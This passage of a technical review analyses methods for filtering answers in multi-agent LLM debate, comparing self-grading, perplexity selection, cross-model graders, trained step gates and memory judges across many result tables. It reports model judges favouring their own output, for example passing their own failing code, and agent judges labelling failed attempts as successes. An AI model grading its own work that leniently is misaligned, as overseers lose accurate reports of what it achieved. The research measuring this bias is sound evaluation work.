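Wataoka and colleagues measured preferences about chat replies, where style matters a lot, and the models they used are now old. A grader checking arithmetic has firmer evidence to go on. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) also reports that familiarity doesn't fully explain why models favor their own output. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each of nine open judges, the judges were still 1.48 times as likely to overlook a failure in their own output as in an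 unrelated model's on programming tasks. The ratio was 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on instructions such as "no commas", where there was no sign of the bias.

Hesitation also seems to affect P(True) and token probabilities differently. Taubenfeld and colleagues had two people look for signs of weak reasoning in 90 responses without seeing the model's scores. The signs appeared in 67% of the responses with relatively low P(True) and 33% of those with relatively high P(True). Incomplete calculations appeared in 22% of the low-scoring responses and 2% of the high-scoring ones. Wavering among several answers was about equally common in both groups, at 11% of the low-scoring responses and 16% of the high-scoring ones. Fu and colleagues saw token confidence drop sharply around words such as "wait" and "however". The two signals may therefore overlap less on reasoning problems than on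 chat replies, though this comparison is indirect.

None of these studies tests self-grading combined with perplexity. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) comes closest, with a test of GPT-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA. Agreement among samples had a rank correlation of 0.31 with whether the majority answer was right, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Averaging the ranks from different signals gave 0.30, no better than agreement alone, but it cut the calibration error from 0.30 to 0.13. With only 50 questions, the uncertainty in each correlation is larger than the differences between them.

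### Agreement among samples

A debate already produces several answers, so checking whether they agree requires no extra ones. But answers can agree because they share a mistake. Ding analyzed results that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected by drawing 50 answers to each question. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and in those cases the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which was at least as accurate overall, reached this level of agreement in 62% of cases and was then wrong 36% of the time.

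Shuffling the multiple-choice options showed that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. Asking GPT-4.1-mini to reason step by step lowered the error rate to 28% when agreement was high. These models have no extended thinking, so the rates may not carry over to current reasoning models. In an exploratory check, however, two Claude models from 2025 and 2026 chose the same wrong options as the GPT models more often than expected by chance.

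Semantic entropy refines this idea for answers that express the same meaning in different words. In the method that Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2023 and 2024, a model groups sampled answers by meaning, and the score is

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. With three answers, $H$ is 0 if all of them agree, 0.64 if two agree and 1.10 if all differ. A high value suggests that the model is unsure.

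Semantic entropy is calculated over the whole set of answers to a question, so each answer gets the same score. It can help identify debates that may need more checking, but not which answer to remove. The number of answers that share a meaning can be used for that, but keeping only the largest such group is a majority vote before the next round.

### A different model as grader

Testing graders on code gives a clear measure of how often they accept their own mistakes. Pombal and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 177 problems. The models then judged whether each program would pass each test, and the test results showed which judgments were right.

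GPT-5 wrongly judged as passed 38% of the 337 tests that its own programs failed, but only 1.9% of the failures by models from other developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed 30% of its own failures and 17% of those by other developers' models. Qwen3-235B wrongly passed slightly fewer of its own failures (6.3%) than of those by other developers' models (7.6%).

A strong model's remaining bugs tend to be subtle, which explains some of GPT-5's difficulty. Other judges also found GPT-5's failures hard to judge, and across all 12 models, those that programmed better generally had failures that were harder to judge. But when Pombal and colleagues considered only tests that both GPT-5 and a model of similar ability had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program as the other model's.

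This is a strong argument for using another developer's model to grade, at least for code. A panel can also help. On the instruction-following tasks, a majority vote of five judges from different developers reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and was at least as accurate as its members. Most of the benefit came from including good judges, and less from their variety.

### Running code, looking up sources and checking proofs

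Running the tests would have exposed all 337 of GPT-5's failures. Test results don't depend on how plausible a program looks or who wrote it. However, tests cover only the inputs they contain, and most questions in a debate have no tests. For an arithmetic problem, an agent can sometimes write a short program to repeat the calculation, but a program based on a misreading of the problem will produce the same wrong answer.

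Looking up facts is less reliable. To label their training data, Obeso and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check names, dates and similar details with web searches. In their test on rewritten Wikipedia passages with 904 planted errors, this procedure caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. If false alarms were independent, an answer with ten correct details would have an 82% chance of being flagged at least once. A grader that rejects an answer for any flagged detail would therefore discard most long, correct answers. It would be more practical to remove an answer only when a source contradicts a detail that its conclusion depends on.

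A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so fluent wording can't influence it. Someone must first translate both the question and the solution into a formal language, and the checker doesn't test whether the translation matches the original question. If the formal version of the café problem included only the afternoon's muffins, the checker would accept a proof that the answer is $72.

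The table compares the costs and weaknesses of all these checks.

| Check | What it needs | Extra cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grading label | The answer's text | Rereading each answer, plus any discussion | Mistakes the model would make again |
| P(True) | The probability of the rating | About 20 tokens per answer if asked in the same conversation | The same mistakes; results vary with the prompt |
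| Perplexity | The probabilities of the answer's tokens | Almost none | Confident errors and single wrong tokens |
| Agreement | Several answers | None in a debate | Shared misconceptions |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers and a model to group them | Comparing meanings | Differences between answers to one question |
| Probe | Activations and labeled examples | Almost none after training | Errors unlike those in its training data |
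| Different model | Access to a second model | Reading each answer | Errors that both models find plausible |
| Running code | A program and tests | Computing time | Bugs the tests don't cover |
| Looking up sources | A search tool | Several searches per answer | Faulty reasoning from true facts |
| Proof checker | A formal question and proof | Translation into formal language | A misread question |

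## What the filters do to accuracy in multi-agent debate

Tian and colleagues tested both filters in debates with three agents and two rounds. They used four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. For GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro, they ran each method five times with different random seeds, using 100 randomly chosen questions per run. The 2024 and 2025 AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so they used every problem.

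The table compares some of their results for filtered debate with those for a single answer, a majority vote over six answers, and plain debate. Self-grading in the table uses the lenient rule.

| Model and test | One answer | Vote of six | Plain debate | Self-grading | Lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 77.8% | 82.0% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MMLU-Pro | 39.6% | 41.4% | 34.2% | 35.0% | 37.0% |
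| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 95.2% | 96.4% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 34.2% | 44.4% | 38.6% | 37.0% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MMLU-Pro | 27.8% | 32.2% | 31.2% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 79.0% | 88.8% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 64.8% | 83.6% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 97.4% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 96.6% |

Lowest-perplexity selection's largest gain over plain debate was 9 points, in the first row. But plain debate did unusually badly there, scoring 6.6 points below a single answer from the same model. Selection therefore scored 2.4 points above the single answer, and 1.8 points below the vote. On MMLU-Pro, selection recovered only about half of the accuracy that debate had lost.

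Selection helped the other models less and sometimes lowered their accuracy. On MATH, QwQ-32B scored 80.8% with a single answer, 79.2% with plain debate and 75.0% with selection. Both filters lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 2.8 points. Across the four models and the three larger tests, selection raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points, but without the 9-point gain it lowered accuracy by an average of 0.5 points.

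Self-grading changed even less. On MATH and GSM8K, its accuracy was never more than 2.8 points from that of plain debate.

### How much of this could be chance

The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was typically 2 to 5 points. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the difference between their five-run averages has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so gaps smaller than 4 or 5 points could easily be chance. The 9-point gain is too large to be easily explained by chance. QwQ-32B's loss on MATH is borderline, and most of the other differences are well within the range that chance could produce.

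Every method used the same seeds, so they probably all faced the same questions in each run. Comparing them run by run would then be more precise, but the published tables give only averages and standard deviations.

The AIME results are weaker evidence because one problem is worth 3.3 points. Selection raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 6.7% to 13.3% in both years, a change from two correct answers to four. On the 2024 problems, selection lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 13.3% to 6.7%. Each AIME score probably comes from a single run, because every score corresponds to a whole number of problems, and averages over five runs rarely would.

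### Removing wrong answers or just removing text

Self-grading under the strict rule also worked with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on both MMLU-Pro and MATH. The rule had mixed effects on the other two models that Tian and colleagues tested it on.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, lenient | MMLU-Pro, strict | MATH, lenient | MATH, strict | GSM8K, lenient | GSM8K, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.0% | 40.8% | 71.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
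| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.4% | 56.8% | 54.8% | 89.0% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 30.8% | 26.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% | 80.8% | 82.6% |

Selection and the strict rule may both have helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B by leaving less text in the prompt. When Tian and colleagues added agents to debates with this model, accuracy fell, and they attributed the drop to overlong outputs. They had capped the model's length at 4,096 tokens, compared with 24,064 for Qwen2.5-7B. If long prompts also caused the poor result in the three-agent debate, deleting answers would help even if the filter chose badly which ones to delete.

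Keeping one answer at random would test this explanation, but Tian and colleagues didn't include that condition. The closest is their comparison with Sparse MAD, a form of debate in which each agent reads only two other agents' answers, whatever their quality. They used six agents and two rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, Sparse MAD did about as well as the filters:

| Method | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
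| Self-grading | 44.6% | 60.8% | 93.6% |
| Lowest perplexity | 42.2% | 58.8% | 92.8% |
| Sparse MAD | 44.2% | 59.2% | 94.2% |

For this model, there is little sign that scoring the answers was better than ignoring their quality.

The same comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B is hard to interpret. On MATH, sparse MAD scored 76.4%, compared with 62.8% for self-grading and 63.8% for selection. On MMLU-Pro, sparse MAD scored 38.6%, while the filters scored 66.2% and 67.4%, almost twice their results with three agents. Tian and colleagues present the MMLU-Pro result as evidence that their filters generalize better, but they don't explain why adding three agents would raise the filters' accuracy by 30 points on MMLU-Pro and lower selection's by 16 on MATH. Longer prompts can't explain selection's drop, because selection leaves one answer in the prompt however many agents there are.

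### Whether stronger models favor perplexity

Tian and colleagues conclude that self-grading suits weak models and perplexity suits strong ones. They count Qwen2.5-7B as weak and the other three models as strong. This ranking is doubtful because DeepSeek-Math-7B did worse than Qwen2.5-7B in plain debate on all three larger tests, including MATH, where it scored 38.6% against Qwen2.5-7B's 55.6%.

QwQ-32B is clearly the strongest of the four models, and selection lowered its accuracy on all three larger tests. On the AIME, selection beat self-grading by one problem in each year.

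The conclusion therefore depends mostly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose results support it only when self-grading uses the lenient rule. With the strict rule, self-grading did better than selection on MATH and MMLU-Pro and equally well on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also the model run at a low temperature, because at 1.0 its output contained many unrecognized characters, so the result may reflect the temperature as much as the model.

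### Tests by developers of rival methods

Three later papers test these filters, and all three propose competing methods. Their authors had little reason to tune the filters, so a poor result may be partly due to how they were implemented. This concern applies less to the papers' comparisons between plain debate and voting.

*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder filter that keeps the half of the answers with the lowest perplexity. Four agents debated for two rounds on six tests, including arithmetic, GSM8K and medical questions. The table gives average accuracy.

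| Model | Vote of four | Plain debate | Lowest-perplexity half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 58.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 61.4% |

The filter helped one model and hurt the other three. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 85.4% to 64.1%. Some results were very unstable. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B's arithmetic score with the filter had a standard deviation of 24.8 points over three runs.

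The results for voting also show how noisy the experiment was. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the tests with agents that read only some of the others' answers. That change can't affect a vote over the agents' first answers, yet voting scored 49.4% on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B in one set of results and 60.4% in the other, so differences of a few points between methods are not convincing.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, ran three agents for up to three rounds. They tested the hardest MATH500 problems, TruthfulQA, and the economics and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Both filters did worse than plain debate on average for all three of the main models:

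| Model | Vote of nine | Plain debate | Self-grading | Lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.3% | 57.1% | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 77.1% | 76.1% | 73.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.6% | 48.4% | 41.8% | 43.8% |

The paper gives selection's average for Gemma as 44.8%, but the four scores behind it average 43.8%.

Much of the accuracy loss came from TruthfulQA. Without it, self-grading beats plain debate by 3 points with Qwen3-8B and ties it with Gemma. Selection is 0.6 points behind plain debate with Qwen3-8B and 2 points ahead with Gemma. Only Qwen2.5-7B still does clearly worse with both filters. Its accuracy on the hardest MATH500 problems fell from 51.5% to 40.3% with selection, a loss of 15 problems out of 134. Tian and colleagues found a loss of 1.4 points for the same model on MATH, but they used problems of all levels and filtered once instead of up to twice.

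The third paper, *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026), also used three agents and three rounds. With Qwen3-8B, selection scored about the same as plain debate on four mathematics tests (65.1% against 65.3%) and slightly higher on four sets of knowledge and science questions (67.7% against 65.5%). It used about 35% to 40% fewer tokens.

The two papers disagree most about TruthfulQA. Wu and colleagues tested selection on the open model and self-grading on the three closed ones.

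| Test and model | Plain debate | Self-grading | Lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.1% | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| Jin and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Jin and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B | 69.2% | 42.8% | 44.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | not tested | 73.0% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 72.0% | 62.5% | not tested |
| Wu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 77.0% | not tested |
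| Wu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.0% | 90.0% | not tested |

TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, so a loss from selection is unsurprising, but Gemma's 44.8% is far below the 62.7% that a single answer scored. Copying a random first-round answer would do better. Self-grading, which uses a very different score, lost about as much with each model. This suggests that the two filters share a cause, such as how the software builds the prompt after deleting answers. For Qwen3-8B, selection helps in one paper and hurts in the other, although the two papers used different sets of questions.

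Wu and colleagues also measured how often an agent with the right answer switched to a wrong answer that most of the group held. With Qwen3-8B, selection reduced this rate from 43% to 33% on GSM8K and from 42% to 31% on TruthfulQA. But the rate rose from 51% to 71% on MATH-500 and from 23% to 63% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. If the filter keeps a wrong answer, the next prompt for an agent that was right may contain only that answer. The ARC-Challenge figures may come from few cases, because the model got 90% of those questions right.

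### Self-grading with stronger models

The most favorable later results for self-grading come from the two strongest models that Wu and colleagues tested. The mathematics tests were GSM-Hard (a version of GSM8K with larger numbers), the 2024 AIME and a set of International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and the other tests were TruthfulQA, difficult medical questions and GPQA.

| Model and tests | Plain debate | Self-grading |
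|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, mathematics | 49.3% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, other questions | 61.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, mathematics | 51.1% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, other questions | 72.0% | 75.3% |

Each test had 100 questions, except AIME, which had 30, so the difference for one model on one test means little. But self-grading was ahead in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. If it had no effect, a result at least that lopsided would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The exception was Claude on the medical questions, where self-grading scored four points lower.

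This pattern contradicts the claim that self-grading mainly suits weak models. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained only 0.2 points on mathematics and lost 1.6 on the other questions. Wu and colleagues couldn't test selection on any of these three models, because the services don't provide the token probabilities it requires.

### What a perfect score would add

Checking the agents' answers against the correct ones during a debate shows how much a better filter could improve accuracy. *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) ran this test with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using three agents and three rounds. It reduced the influence of unreliable answers instead of deleting them.

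Their method changes how much attention the model gives to each earlier token when it writes the next one:

1. After each round, the software measures each agent's uncertainty, for example by the average entropy of its predictions.
2. In the next round, it divides the attention on each answer's tokens by that agent's uncertainty.
3. It rescales the results so that the total attention on all the answers stays the same.

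Suppose three answers each receive 20% of the model's attention, and the first agent's uncertainty is 0.5 while the other two have 1.0. Dividing each share by the agent's uncertainty gives 40%, 20% and 20%. Rescaling these to the original total of 60% gives 30%, 15% and 15%.

Yoffe and colleagues compared this with adding a confidence rating from 1 to 10 to each answer in the prompt. They also tested a perfect score in place of the entropy score. In the attention version, the perfect score cut the weight of each wrong answer by a factor of 100,000, which is almost the same as deleting the wrong answers when right and wrong ones appear together.

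| Score and method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 53% | 63% |
| Entropy, rating in the prompt | 54% | 63% |
| Entropy, attention to all answers | 55% | 64% |
| Perfect score, rating in the prompt | 57% | 67% |
| Perfect score, attention to all answers | 67% | 72% |

Filtering with the perfect score raised accuracy by 14 points for Mistral and 9 for Llama, so removing wrong answers can help a lot. Filtering with entropy, which had an average AUROC of 0.627, raised accuracy by only 2 points and 1 point, respectively. For Mistral, each increase of 0.1 in AUROC went with about 6% higher accuracy relative to plain debate.

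With the perfect score, Mistral gained 4 points when the prompt rated every wrong answer 1 out of 10, but 14 points when the software nearly removed those answers from the model's attention. Like the earlier experiments in which warnings failed to protect models, this suggests that removing wrong answers works better than labeling them. Both models are now old, so current models may make better use of a rating.

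### Other ways to choose what agents read

Nguyen and colleagues argue against keeping confident answers, because one that repeats the majority view adds little. In their method, a model reads all the answers and the latest majority vote, then lists the answers that disagree most with one another and with the majority. The software passes those answers to the agents unchanged, along with the vote and each answer's average negative log-probability. If the model lists none, the agents receive all the answers, which avoids the empty prompt that self-grading can produce.

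This method had the highest average accuracy for all four models, between 1.1 and 3 points above the next best. Selecting answers that disagree may not be the main reason. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 74.7%, although the method kept an average of 3.7 of the four answers. Accuracy was still 68.0% when the filter was asked to keep similar answers instead, so some of the gain probably comes from the extra information in the prompt.

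Zhu and colleagues increase disagreement before the debate starts. They sample more answers than there are agents and choose a set with as many different final answers as possible. If five samples give 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9, three agents would start from 12, 15 and 9. This makes the right answer more likely to be in the starting set, but the set doesn't show the agents that three of the five samples agreed.

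So the agents need another way to recognize the right answer. Zhu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train them to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to take account of each other's confidence. Part of the reward is the logarithm of the probability that an agent assigned to the actual outcome. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, before scaling. The two changes beat plain debate and majority vote on six sets of questions. A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), describes calibrated confidence and diversity among the agents as the two factors that mattered in this work. It also covers methods that use confidence to decide which arguments to admit, or to send each question to the cheapest agent that is confident enough.

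**Track records.** The method that Jin and colleagues propose estimates an agent's reliability from earlier debates with known outcomes. For each agent's current answer, the software looks up $K$ similar situations and computes

$$c = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k y_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k},$$

where $s_k$ is the similarity between the current answer and the agent's answer in past situation $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 if that past answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. With similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and right answers in the first and third cases, the score is 1.4/2.0, or 0.7. The prompt labels answers above 0.55 as high confidence and those below 0.45 as low confidence.

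The agents also read the past cases themselves. When the agents disagree, the software favors similar cases that ended well. As agreement grows, it puts more weight on variety, so the agents are more likely to see cases where a similar majority was wrong.

With the filters, average accuracy was 60.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 78.0% for Qwen3-8B and 50.5% for Gemma, 0.9 to 2.1 points above the best other method. The gains were larger when most agents began with a wrong answer. When this happened on economics questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered the right answer 29% of the time, compared with 18% in plain debate.

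Unlike plain debate and voting, the method needs hundreds of questions with known outcomes. Access to past cases doesn't explain the whole gain. Jin and colleagues gave a single agent cases from the same store, and it averaged 62.0% over two models and two tests, compared with 59.9% without the cases and 66.3% for their full method.

Wu and colleagues train a small neural network to decide which agents read each other's answers. For each agent, the network makes a separate yes-or-no choice about every other agent. Its input is the similarity between each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning, so it doesn't need token probabilities or grades. A second network sets each agent's temperature and top-p for the next round. Both networks learn from whether the final answer is right, and the language model doesn't change.

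With Qwen3-8B, this method averaged 72.3% on mathematics and 73.7% on the other questions, 7 to 8 points above plain debate, using about a third of the tokens. Similarity measures agreement rather than correctness, so gains this large are surprising. Some of the improvement may come from the method's control over sampling, which the filters lack. But when Wu and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, removing the choice of peers hurt performance most.

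The networks also worked outside the subject they were trained on. Networks trained only on mathematics raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 72.0% to 76.0%, while those trained on science questions raised it to 83.5%. This suggests that some of what they learned about when agents should use one another's answers is general, and some is specific to the type of question.

### Filtered debate against a vote of equal cost

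A vote among six answers uses fewer tokens than a two-round debate among three agents, because no agent reads the others' work. In the earlier example with 500-token answers, the vote would use 3,600 tokens and the debate with selection would use 5,100, which is enough for a vote among eight answers.

Tian and colleagues measured similar token use and running times. The vote of six usually used about half as many tokens as plain debate, so in most cases it also used fewer than debate with either filter. Selection used fewer tokens than plain debate but took about as long, probably because most of the time goes into writing answers rather than reading them.

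Tian and colleagues found that neither filter helped the two small mathematics models enough to beat even this lower-compute vote on any of the three larger tests. The strict rule brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to within a point of the vote on all three. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, scoring 89.0% on GSM8K with either filter and 83.6% with the vote.

Wu and colleagues allow a comparison at more similar token use, because they include both a vote of three and a vote of 16. Each cell gives average accuracy and thousands of tokens per question. The filter is selection for Qwen3-8B and self-grading for GPT-4o-mini.

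| Model and tests | Vote of three | Vote of 16 | Filtered debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 65.2%, 4.5 | 66.6%, 23.7 | 65.1%, 21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, other questions | 68.2%, 3.0 | 66.9%, 11.9 | 67.7%, 14.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 55.5%, 2.0 | 59.7%, 11.1 | 57.1%, 18.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, other questions | 68.9%, 1.7 | 70.3%, 9.3 | 68.0%, 11.0 |

For Qwen3-8B, a vote among three agents was as accurate as filtered debate and used about a fifth of the tokens. For GPT-4o-mini, a vote among 16 answers was 2 to 3 points more accurate than filtered debate and still used fewer tokens. The smaller vote sometimes beat the larger one, perhaps because its three agents had different instructions, while the 16 answers all came from the same instructions. On the nonmathematical questions, for example, one of the three agents worked by elimination and another looked for traps in the wording.

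Debate clearly beat voting in one case, with Qwen3-8B, where Jin and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 77.1% for plain debate and 70.6% for a vote over nine answers. The gap was 15 points on the hardest MATH500 problems. Debate also used fewer tokens, 6,160 per economics question compared with 14,670 for the vote, because it stopped as soon as all three agents agreed. A vote could also save tokens by sampling three answers and continuing only if they differ.

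Debate with either filter also beat voting with this model, but its average accuracy was lower than that of plain debate. The same was true for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. In both cases, the advantage over voting came from the debate itself, and filtering reduced it.

Debate may outperform voting partly because a second round lets agents replace unusable answers. Tian and colleagues required a strict output format, and Jin and colleagues cut off each response at 6,144 tokens. An agent whose first answer broke the format or stopped too early can give a usable one later in a debate, while a vote loses that answer. Fixing the format or raising the limit might therefore narrow the gap.

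Self-grading improved debate most consistently for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On those two models, Wu and colleagues compared it only with other forms of debate, so it remains unknown whether a vote would have matched its gains of up to 3.5 points while using fewer tokens.

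## Filtering single reasoning steps and stored memories

One bad step early in a solution can ruin everything after it. A filter applied only to finished answers has to discard the good steps along with the bad one, whereas a step filter checks each step before the model writes the next.

Suppose a solution has nine steps, and each has a 10% chance of containing a mistake that the model never recovers from. Then 39% of solutions have no such mistake. Suppose a filter rejects 60% of the bad steps and 5% of the good ones, and the model rewrites each rejected step until one passes. Then 4.5% of the accepted steps are bad, and 66% of solutions have no bad steps. The rewriting adds about 12% to the number of tokens.

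### Rejecting a step before the next one

Xiong and colleagues built a filter of this kind, in which a "gate" scores each step and the model rewrites any step that scores too low. Each step is a segment of up to 2,048 tokens, and a typical solution by Qwen3-14B has about nine steps. After eight failed attempts at one step, the software keeps the attempt with the highest score. It also stops rejecting steps after 12 rejections on one problem.

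To train the gate, the researchers needed examples of good and bad steps. They defined the "recoverability" of a partial solution as the chance that the model will reach the right answer from there:

$$V(q,p) = P(\text{right final answer} \mid q, p),$$

where $q$ is the problem and $p$ is the solution so far. They estimated this by having the model finish the same partial solution up to 16 times.

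The obvious label for a step is the change in recoverability that it causes, but this is usually too small to measure. In one solution they examined, the average change was about 0.05, and detecting a change that small reliably would take about 1,600 completions before the step and 1,600 after it. They therefore compared each partial solution with the untouched problem:

1. If recoverability is clearly above 70% of its starting value, the step counts as good.
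2. The first step that brings it clearly below 70% counts as bad.
3. Later steps get no label, because they start from damage that they may not have caused.
4. Steps too close to the line to call get no label either.

For a problem that starts at 0.89, the threshold is 0.62. The third rule matters because labeling every step below the threshold as bad lowered Qwen3-14B's final accuracy from 64.6% to 57.1%.

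The gate is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. The software turns it on to grade a step and off before the model writes, so the original model is unchanged. The score is the probability of "+" as the next token, divided by the combined probability of "+" and "−". This score is essentially a trained version of P(True).

The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition mathematics problems, followed by the number of generated tokens relative to a single solution.

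| Method | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 54.5%, 1.00 | 25.1%, 1.00 | 56.7%, 1.00 |
| Random rejection of steps | 54.5%, 1.14 | 20.9%, 1.26 | 60.3%, 1.14 |
| Rewriting low-confidence steps | 58.2%, 0.98 | 22.9%, 1.04 | 59.3%, 1.00 |
| Separate model rejects steps | 56.2%, 1.14 | 24.8%, 1.12 | 56.3%, 1.11 |
| Trained gate | 64.6%, 1.21 | 30.5%, 1.40 | 66.8%, 1.28 |
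| Vote of eight | 62.4%, 8.11 | 30.2%, 8.06 | 70.6%, 7.34 |
| Model picks one of eight solutions | 65.1%, 8.24 | 13.6%, 8.27 | 70.5%, 7.40 |

The gate raised accuracy by 5.4 to 10.1 points and used 1.21 to 1.40 times as many tokens. With two of the models, it also slightly beat a vote of eight that used six to seven times as many tokens as the gate, but the third model did better with the vote. These token counts leave out the text that the gate reads, but reading it took little time. For Qwen3-14B, a full test run took 1.26 hours with the gate and 1.09 hours without it.

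### What training adds to a prompt

Xiong and colleagues didn't test the same step filter with an untrained prompt, so readers have to infer the value of training from other comparisons. The closest one is in the last row of the table, where the model is prompted to read eight finished solutions and pick one. This method worked about as well as the trained gate for Qwen3-14B and better for GPT-OSS-20B. But it nearly halved the accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while the gate helped all three models.

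Rejecting steps at random, which tests the effect of rewriting alone, helped only GPT-OSS-20B. The trained gate beat random rejection by 6.5 to 10.1 points, so most of the improvement comes from choosing which steps to reject. Rewriting low-confidence steps added almost no overhead but was less effective, raising accuracy by only 2.6 to 3.7 points with two models and lowering it by 2.2 points with the third.

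Part of the gate's training compared steps written from the same point. Without those comparisons, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 58.5%. As with whole answers, recognizing hard problems doesn't help a gate choose between two ways to continue, and neither does recognizing solutions that have already gone wrong.

Training each model took about 200 hours on one server and used 1,004 problems whose answers a program can check. All the tests were competition mathematics, so the gate may work less well on questions without clear answers.

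Checking more often, every 256 or 512 tokens, gave about the same accuracy as a single unfiltered solution. Accuracy was 64% to 65% with steps of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens and 62.2% with steps of 8,192. Very short steps may not contain enough text for the gate to assess, and rejecting a very long step discards more text.

### Earlier checks on steps and phrases

Models graded their own reasoning steps before anyone trained gates to do it. *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (2023) combines self-grading with beam search, which develops several partial solutions at once. The model grades each new step, and the search uses the grades to choose which partial solutions to continue, with some randomness to keep them from becoming too similar.

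Beam search is still used, now with separate evaluators that score partial solutions. One configuration in *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) keeps five partial solutions and extends each in four ways, so every stage requires 20 new continuations of up to 256 tokens. Xiong and colleagues' method needs only about 1.3 attempts per step, because the model writes an alternative only after the gate rejects a step.

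A filter can also check units smaller than a step. In 2023, Varshney and colleagues proposed checking low-probability phrases before the model continues writing. This avoids averaging over tokens, as perplexity does, but still misses mistakes to which the model assigns high probability. Obeso and colleagues tested a newer alternative, trained probes that can score every token as the model writes it.

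### How an agent grades its own attempts

With stored memories, which rarely include several attempts at the same task, grading does most of the filtering.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common procedure. After each task, a model reads the request and the record of the attempt, then labels the attempt a success or a failure without seeing the right answer. In response to a second prompt, the model lists strategies worth repeating if the label was "success", or mistakes to avoid if it was "failure". The software stores these lessons, and when a new task arrives, it finds the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

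On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3%. The judge correctly labeled 72.7% of attempts on the shopping site. To see how much its mistakes mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced it with simulated judges that flipped the true label at random. Success rates were similar for judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, and highest with true labels.

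Random flips are probably less harmful than the mistakes of a real judge, which tends to accept failures that look like successes. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) ran the same method with newer models and compared the judge's labels with the true outcomes. On the shopping site, 52.9% of the attempts labeled successful with Gemini 3 Flash had failed, as had 59.5% with GPT-5.4-mini. Across three sites, this share ranged from 30% to 60%.

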